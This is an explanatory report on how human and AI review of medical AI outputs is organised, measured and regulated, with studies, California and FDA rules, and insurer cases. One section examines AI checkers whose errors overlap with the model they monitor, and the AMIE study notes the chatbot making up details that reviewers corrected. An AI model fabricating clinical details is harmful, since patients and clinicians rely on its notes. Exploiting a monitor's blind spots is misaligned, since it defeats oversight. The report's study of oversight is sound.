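How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on how their employer organises the work. A hospital, for example, decides which outputs a pharmacist reads, whether she sees the AI's answer before forming her own view, and whether a colleague repeats her check. These choices also determine how long review takes and which errors reviewers are most likely to miss.

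### Approval of every output

In the most familiar arrangement, the reviewer receives a complete draft, ideally alongside the source material, and edits, approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Every case takes up some of a professional's time, however good the software is.

Checking drafted medical notes can be worth the time. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into medical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions, such as a missing allergy, may be especially hard to spot because there is no wrong word on the page to correct.

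Doctors may spend more time correcting AI replies to patients than they would need to write their own. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports this conclusion from an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors.

Doctors who review AI drafts can save time by reading less carefully. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. That suggests a catch rate of only 25% to 35%, yet 75% of the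 physicians considered the drafts safe.

### Google's test of delayed physician review

A doctor can approve every output without being present while the AI works. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients by text and leaves the decisions to a physician who reviews the case later. Some earlier services needed a doctor on hand. For example, a general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, within 15 minutes.

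AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to narrow it down. It is not allowed to tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment. A second AI program checks each reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if necessary. When the interview ends, AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can read the transcript, edit the note and the message, and approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

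Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE, once with a physician with only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians graded the results. An AI grader scored the diagnoses against the known answers.

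| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison probably understates what the clinicians can do. They had no training in this format, and physicians normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient as they go.

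The reviewers' edits are more informative about oversight because the graders saw AMIE's notes before and after editing. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Graders also thought reviewers had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43% of cases. However, the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and graders may have had different clinical settings in mind, which would make some sensible edits look like mistakes.

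Review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The arrangement also kept a physician responsible for the decision, but there is little sign that it made the diagnoses more accurate.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can instead assess the raw case, such as a scan or a loan application, and record her own judgment before she sees the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from shaping her first impression and leaves a record of every disagreement. But she has to do the whole job herself, so the AI saves her no time. She may also abandon a correct answer once she sees the AI's wrong one, as participants did in the heart-sound experiment.

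One remedy is to hide the AI's answer from the first reviewers and settle disagreements in a separate meeting. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial by Dembrower and colleagues that did this with mammograms. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a preset threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The two radiologists and the AI together found 269 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists alone.

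This works well for a scan, which a radiologist can read quickly, but is much less practical for a summary of hundreds of pages of records.

### Two-person approval

Two people can also check the same output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, recommends this for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for the two reviewers to work independently, with a record of how often they agree and a formal way to resolve disputes.

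A second check may not reduce errors if the first checker influences it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, sent observers to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double-checks, but rarely did so independently. Usually one nurse told the other something that could influence the second check, and these "primed" checks were no better than a single check at reducing errors or their severity. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

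*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to proper double-checking. The second signature can also make each nurse feel less responsible. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found fewer errors with double-checking (2.12 per thousand doses against 2.98), but its researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

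Even when two reviewers are independent, the result depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and each reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 16 | 88 | 104 |
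| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 64 | 2 | 66 |

If either of two reviewers can override the system's output, they catch 84% of its errors but wrongly override so many correct outputs that more end up wrong than if nobody had checked. If both must agree to an override, the fewest outputs end up wrong, but four times as many of the system's own errors get through. The first rule is safer for a child's medicine, where a needless override usually leads only to a phone call. A bank that cares equally about wrongly granted and wrongly refused loans would do better with the second.

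### Review triggered by uncertainty

Many systems can attach a confidence level to each output and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. When it cannot answer a question, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

Reviewing only the outputs that a system marks as uncertain can make review cheaper and more accurate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the system marks 100 as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. The reviewer in the earlier example would correct about seven of those 12 and spoil about four correct outputs, which would reduce the number of errors from 20 to about 17. If she reviewed all 1,000 outputs, the number would rise to 57. Her checking reduces errors only when more than 7.7% of the outputs she sees are wrong, and 12% of the marked outputs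 are.

The eight errors that the system makes with confidence reach people unchecked. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns that most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits and so may not hand cases over to a person when they should. A hospital using this arrangement should also check some of the confident outputs, or it will not know how many are wrong.

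### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for giving human reviewers more of the difficult cases comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The trial allocated radiologists' time according to estimated cancer risk, not the software's uncertainty.

Two radiologists normally read each scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a different procedure for the AI group. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the flag was obviously false.

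When a scan's risk score was 8 or higher, the software marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They knew the score throughout, and the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, so the readings were not fully independent. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read scans alone.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The numbers of readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

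| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening met their standard for being no worse.

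The 44% cut in workload follows almost directly from the allocation rule. If nine in ten scans are each read by one radiologist and the rest by two, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer.

A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that software alone could safely clear women. It also tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues counted 68 in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 45 in the other group.

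The rule is weakest when a cancer gets a low score. In earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues, scans that scored 10 included 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the cancers that screening had missed were therefore on scans that would now get one reader instead of two. The final results suggest that using one reader for these scans did not cause more missed cancers overall.

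### Random sampling

With random sampling, outputs take effect without individual approval, and an auditor later rechecks some of them. This costs little and includes outputs the system was confident about. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and wants the sample to contain different kinds of outcome. If a bank rechecked only its refusals, the audit would miss loans it should not have made.

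Checking a small sample of decisions does little for the people affected by mistakes, because most mistakes fall outside the sample. If a lender's software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions a week and an auditor rechecks 100, she will see two of the mistakes on average, and in about one week in eight she will see none. A small sample is also weak evidence that errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, she needs about 300 cases in a row without a mistake. For 0.1%, she needs about 3,000, and both figures assume that she recognises every error she sees.

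Reviewing only a sample of outputs suits systems whose error rate is already low and whose mistakes the organisation can correct. Sampling can also follow a period of full review. Utah's prescription pilots, for example, reduce physician review in stages.

### Checking with a second AI

A second AI can review every output at little cost and without fatigue. Its value as a reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first AI.

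Suppose two models separately check the same 1,000 false statements about drug doses. The first wrongly accepts 100 and the second wrongly accepts 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model accepts 5% of the statements that the first accepted, so five get past both. If the first model accepts every false statement that the second accepts, 50 get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. The share of false statements that both models accept is

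e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. They tested 15 openly available models and, with one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, found an average correlation of 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Putting these correlations into the dose example gives the middle rows of this table.

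| Relationship between the models' mistakes | False statements that both accept, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5 |
| Different families (ρ = 0.26) | 22 |
| Same family (ρ = 0.36) | 29 |
| Complete overlap | 50 |

Even when two models from different families check the same statements, the second misses 5% of false statements overall but 22% of those the first missed. As a result, over four times as many false statements get past both models as would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues add that the overlap in errors may be greater when one model checks text written by another.

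Choosing a checker from a different model family helped less in practice than the table implies. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Differences in accuracy between pairs of models mattered more, so a hospital should choose a checker mainly for its accuracy on the hospital's own task.

Better models may share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge also made correlated errors,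 including confident ones, and that passing cases from one to the other gained little.

An auditor can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers by asking two models to judge a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made a shared mistake. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test doesn't detect their mistake.

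AI checkers are most promising for narrow rules. In the AMIE study, the program that screened replies had a single task, and graders found no reply that definitely contained individual advice. An ordinary dose calculator may be an even better second check on a prescription, because it is unlikely to make a language model's reasoning mistakes. It would not help, though, if the patient's record contained the wrong weight.

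### Testing the reviewers

Whichever arrangement an organisation chooses, it needs to know how well its reviewers perform. The most direct method is for a manager to add outputs known to be wrong to the normal queue, count how many the reviewer stops, and remove the rest before they reach anyone. Adding outputs known to be correct also gives an estimate of the false-override rate. EDPS recommends running such tests regularly and recording accuracy and speed, provided the tests do not affect the public or the reviewers' normal work.

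Judging an individual reviewer takes many planted errors. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, while catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. With one planted error per hundred outputs, the doctor who approves 300 recommendations a day would see 100 of them in about seven weeks. The planted errors also need to resemble the software's real mistakes, since catching an absurd dose is little evidence that a reviewer would catch a subtler error.

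*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests a different test called mystery shopping. An organisation gives deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI, to check that their input is meaningful.

Limits on workload make such results easier to achieve. The EDPS wants a maximum number of cases per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. Software can also record how long each case stays open, which would show if a reviewer approved a ten-page summary in eight seconds without reading it. A cap on cases is probably more useful than a minimum time, because forcing a reviewer to wait a minute before she can click "approve" would not make her read the summary.

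Organisations should log every override with the reviewer's reason, but someone has to recheck the overrides to see how many corrected a real error. The log also omits errors the reviewer missed, so an auditor needs to recheck some approved outputs, preferably without knowing the reviewer's decision. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, the reviewer approved 939 of 1,000 outputs, including eight wrong ones, and a random sample of 100 approvals has about a 40% chance of including none of the eight. Planting errors is therefore a faster way to measure the catch rate, though audits find the mistakes the software really makes.

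The EDPS proposes error detection and override frequency as performance measures. Override frequency makes a poor target, because a reviewer can meet it by rejecting correct outputs. The EDPS also suggests testing reviewers from time to time without the AI, which would help reveal any loss of skill like that seen in the Polish colonoscopy study.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests of real performance, which are expensive. A hospital could reasonably use a checklist for appointment reminders and reserve performance tests for drug doses, planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

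### Before and after launch

Reviewers have fewer errors to catch if the organisation tests the system properly before using it. Software that did well in its developer's tests may do worse with a particular hospital's scanners or patients. The hospital can first run it on past cases with known outcomes, then run it on current cases without showing staff the results, and finally use it in the care of a small number of patients under close supervision.

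*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Patients chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment while a physician watched each conversation live. The physician had to interrupt if anyone seemed at risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No physician had to step in. The patient's final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, but the clinic's practitioners wrote more practical and cost-effective plans.

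The result justifies a larger trial but does not prove safety, because even with no interruptions in 100 conversations, the true interruption rate could still be as high as 3%. The study also left out pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, so a clinic that handles either would need further tests.

Outside evaluation matters because developers have an interest in good results. Google's parent company funded the 2025 AMIE study and employed nearly all of its authors, whereas Swedish charities and public bodies paid for the mammography trial. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends independent audits that cover the reviewers' work as well as the software. Banks have a related practice called effective challenge, in which people independent of a model's developers question the model.

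After launch, staff and patients need an easy way to report mistakes, including those caught in time. When something goes wrong, the EDPS advises organisations to look for the underlying cause rather than a scapegoat. If a pharmacist approves a wrong dose because the screen hid the child's weight, disciplining her will not prevent the next error.

Drift is hard to monitor when the true outcome takes a long time to appear. A screening programme may need two years to count its interval cancers, but it can watch for earlier signs of drift. For example, the Swedish software should give about a tenth of scans a score of 10. If the share rose to 15%, the clinic would know that its scanners, patients or software had changed. Gaube and colleagues suggest automated warnings when key measures fall outside set limits.

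Results from routine use can also show whether a trial's benefits last. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark's screening programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand screenings with AI, and false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per thousand with AI and 5.7 without it. Both results are consistent with the Swedish trial. However, neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

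An update to an AI system can make earlier evidence out of date. The EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because reviewers may have learned to look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

An organisation should also decide before launch what would make it switch the system off. The Swedish researchers set a minimum of three detected cancers per thousand women and checked the detection rate after 80,000 women had enrolled. The rate in the AI group was 6.1 per thousand, so the trial continued. Frontline staff may notice a failure sooner than any planned analysis, and the EDPS wants them to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

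Switching the system off is safe only if people can take over the work. The ICO advises organisations to plan for a return to manual or partly manual processing while developers fix the fault. That could be hard for a clinic that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload seen in the Swedish trial, because going back to two radiologists per scan would require about 79% more readings.

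## Clinical care and health insurance

Suppose a 78-year-old woman arrives at a hospital in Sacramento with pneumonia. Software summarises her medical record and recommends an antibiotic, which a doctor orders. A language model drafts a message about taking the tablets at home. When she is ready to leave, her insurer's software predicts how many days she will need in a nursing home.

According to *Health care AI regulations*, a guide by the consulting firm RSM, Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI in health care, so federal agencies regulate some of these steps and states regulate others. The guide says the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, counted 250 health-AI bills in 34 states in 2026. Two new California laws take effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, the law will place people along the woman's route as follows.

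| Step | What the software does | Where the law puts a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Summarises her history | No specific rule |
| Recommending treatment | Suggests an antibiotic | The doctor must remain able to use her own judgment |
| Ordering the medicine | Fills in the order | A licensed prescriber must decide |
| Writing to the patient | Drafts the message | Optional, but an unreviewed message needs a disclaimer |
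| Paying for the nursing home | Predicts the length of stay | A physician or other qualified professional must make any refusal on medical grounds |
| Use over several years | Makes thousands of recommendations | The hospital must monitor some tools for bias |

Only the prescription and the refusal to pay need a professional's decision every time.

### The FDA's test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some of the software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency revised in January, explains which software qualifies. It must meet all four of these criteria:

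- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

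The FDA's examples include software, much like the Sacramento hospital's, that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software, but would regulate it as a device if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives only one recommendation. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA still considers a single recommendation to fail the third criterion, but it will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. This spares doctors from reading pointless alternatives. However, the developer has to judge in advance when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one antibiotic on the screen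 has less reason to ask whether another would be better.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, what data it uses, how it works and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also point out gaps in the patient's data, such as a missing kidney test. One of the FDA's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because its developer does not adequately disclose which parts of the record it uses, what mix of patients it was trained on or which factors led to the recommendation.

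Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well the developer explains it. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, and notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. So is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, although the FDA will leave alone a comparable tool that predicts longer-term risk. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency has still not defined "time-critical". A tool that warns of trouble within three days could be classified either way.

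This reasoning resembles Utah's draft rule that review does not count if the clinician has too little time. But the FDA considers how urgent each decision is, not how many decisions the clinician makes. Changes to blood-pressure medicine are rarely urgent, so the software in the earlier example could pass the test even though one doctor approves 300 of its recommendations a day.

The American test also gives human review a different legal role than it has in Europe. The EU AI Act requires human oversight in addition to its other requirements for high-risk software. In the United States, software that a clinician can review can be exempt from the FDA's requirements, including any evaluation before sale. A product that the FDA does evaluate may not need a reviewer. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without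 a specialist interpreting the image.

The exemption makes sense when a doctor can easily check the advice. If the antibiotic software reports that it found no allergy information, she knows to ask the patient about allergies. But the test is only whether the software lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Developers need not show that clinicians do so, or how many wrong recommendations they catch. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers caught between 20% and 67% of errors.

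Software that advises patients or their families directly is a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA says its existing policies apply to such products, and under some of those policies it waives enforcement where the risk is low. Covington notes that the new guidance otherwise does not address consumer-facing tools, so it gives little help to a company that sells a symptom chatbot.

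### California's rules for hospitals and clinics

Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients to include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, according to the legislature's summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of a later act.

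The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone read the drafts, but it also removes the warning to patients regardless of how carefully that person reads. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians sent many erroneous drafts unedited. Under AB 3030, a clinic could send such messages without a disclaimer as long as a physician had read them. Patients would then have less reason to question the mistakes than if nobody had read the drafts, which means a lower d in the earlier formula.

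AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, deals with clinical decisions themselves. Its wording became much weaker before he signed it. The March version would have barred health facilities from using AI for any activity that required a licensed professional's judgment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). The April version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), allowed AI but prohibited basing any clinical decision solely on its output. It required facilities to ensure that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output.

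The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" their own judgment. A doctor who approves every AI recommendation without reading it still has that ability, so the hospital would probably comply with the signed law, though it would have violated the April version of the bill.

The law is firmer about clinical functions reserved for licensed people. A health facility may not use AI to perform one independently or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. California reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a clinic there could not let software renew prescriptions by itself, which Utah's pilots aim to do. The law does not apply to documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders. Medical boards have jurisdiction over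 physicians who break the law, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practising without a licence.

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. National Nurses United, a union, argued in a fact sheet that without clear limits, employers would use AI to cut labour costs, making staffing less safe. The union wanted to reserve patient assessments, diagnoses, hand-offs between staff and clinical documentation for licensed professionals.

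The California Hospital Association, which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, agreed that professionals should keep full authority over decisions, but objected that the March version of the bill would ban AI from any activity involving professional judgment. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a note to legislators, Farouk (2026), the association's vice president for state advocacy, cited AI's role in detecting cancer early and warning staff when patients deteriorate. The association became neutral after the amendments.

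The hospitals were right about the March version of the bill. Reading a mammogram requires professional judgment, so that version could have banned the software used in the Swedish screening trial, even though a radiologist read every scan. The final law does not limit how many recommendations a hospital can give one doctor to approve, so the nurses' concern about staffing remains.

Newsom signed SB 503 on the same day. It covers software that helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care and has a known or foreseeable risk of biased effects. Developers must make reasonable efforts to reduce that risk and give hospitals documentation on the software's intended use, training data, evaluation and limitations. Hospitals must monitor the software regularly and take proportionate steps against bias. SB 503 does not require anyone to approve individual outputs. This is sensible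 because bias is easier to see across many cases than in one.

### Therapy in Illinois and California

Illinois took a stricter approach to mental health care in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. AI can draft treatment plans if a professional reviews and approves them. It can also help with scheduling, billing and notes, but the client must consent in writing before it records or transcribes a session. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

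California's SB 903 borrowed the Illinois law's title and much of its structure, but put human approval where Illinois had put some of its bans. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), AI would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval to do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with patients, unless the FDA had approved or cleared the tool for that use and it met federal privacy rules
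- produce diagnoses, assessment results or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- judge how urgently someone needed therapy, or what kind they needed

Software could have given patients a standard questionnaire, added up the score and sent it to a professional without anyone's approval. It could also have urged a distressed person to see a professional. But it could not have used the score by itself to decide how urgent the case was.

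If a clinic required a therapist to use software whose design made compliance impossible, she would not have faced discipline under the bill for that fault. The clinic would have been responsible for deploying the software lawfully.

LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the restrictions were too broad and would have required a professional to approve even routine screening results. He invited further work on the subject. He also vetoed AB 2575, which concerned clinicians who disagree with an algorithm.

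### Whether mandatory review keeps patients waiting

Newsom's objection to approving routine screening is part of a wider argument that mandatory review limits access to care. If there are too few professionals to read every output, some patients will wait longer or get no help. For those patients, unreviewed software should be compared with having no help.

Suppose a clinic receives 200 screening questionnaires a week, scored by software, and a psychologist needs 15 minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a week. If she has only 40 hours, she can review 160, so the backlog grows by 40 people a week. After ten weeks, 400 people are waiting, which is two and a half weeks of work for her. If one of them is suicidal, the delay could do more harm than a scoring mistake by the software.

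Supporters of SB 903 cited the same shortage of therapists. In *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, noted that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and that more people are turning to chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) added that chatbots claiming to give therapeutic advice had sometimes led to tragic outcomes. The shortage makes people more likely to depend on bad software as well as good, so it does not settle whether the software should work without review.

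A better rule would depend on which mistake the review is meant to prevent. If software wrongly moves somebody to the front of the queue, the psychologist loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly tells somebody she does not need therapy, she may die. The clinic could let software move people up the queue but require a psychologist's approval before it turns anyone away. SB 903 would probably have required approval for both, so Newsom's objection is fair, but it does not show that the state needed no rule.

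Nonalgorithmic reports that Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill in October 2026 under which Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself. Clinics have little reason to use such AI if they cannot bill for it, even where state law permits its use.

The American Medical Association has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk. It is more demanding when insurers use AI. In 2023 its delegates adopted a policy that a human should examine the patient's records before an insurer refuses care, and that reviewers should have relevant expertise and no incentive to refuse. In a survey the AMA published in 2025, 61% of physicians worried that insurers' use of AI was increasing refusals.

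### Who may refuse to pay

Insurers often decide whether treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and sometimes before the patient receives it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

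Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, similarly require a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In 2024 Medicare's administrators added that insurers may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. If the woman in Sacramento has a Medicare Advantage plan, these rules protect her and SB 1120 generally does not, because federal law overrides most state rules for such plans. State insurance law also does not apply to many large employers' health plans.

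These rules focus on refusals, much as Anthropic's policy does, because a mistaken refusal harms a patient who may be too ill to contest it. Requiring professional review only for refusals also saves time, because software can approve straightforward requests. But insurers save money when their reviewers agree with a refusal, so they have little reason to give reviewers enough time to disagree.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

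In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis code with the code for the test or procedure. If the pair did not match Cigna's list, the claim went to a doctor, who could refuse a whole batch at once. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

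Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. Cigna also said that the system reviewed claims after patients had received the service, so it did not deny anyone care.

The first part of Cigna's reply may well be correct, but it does not justify the doctors' signatures. A plan can lawfully decline to cover a vitamin test for most diagnoses, and a computer can apply that rule as well as a doctor. A doctor is useful when the code is wrong or the patient's case is unusual, but she cannot discover either in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. Cigna needed a doctor to sign only if the decision required medical judgment, which the doctors had no time to exercise.

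Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argued that Cigna had used PxDx to decide whether care was medically necessary, although their plans promised that a medical director would decide. A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in March 2025.

### UnitedHealth's predicted nursing-home stays

The dispute over nH Predict concerns care that patients were still receiving. The software came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with earlier patients. In November 2023 the news organisation STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's predictions. Employees may have been free to disagree with the software, but those who did so often would have missed their target. Such a target gives an overseer a personal reason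 not to intervene, which makes Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions relevant here.

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth that month. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and his family paid for his nursing-home care after the insurer stopped covering it. The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on how often patients win their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

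The families also need to prove how often the software was wrong for patients who did not appeal, and the first figure does not establish that. Out of 100,000 refusals, 200 people would appeal and about 180 would win. Those 200 would probably have stronger cases than average, or relatives with the time to pursue them. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were mistaken. The low appeal rate is a better argument for checking refusals before they take effect, since few patients will get them corrected afterwards.

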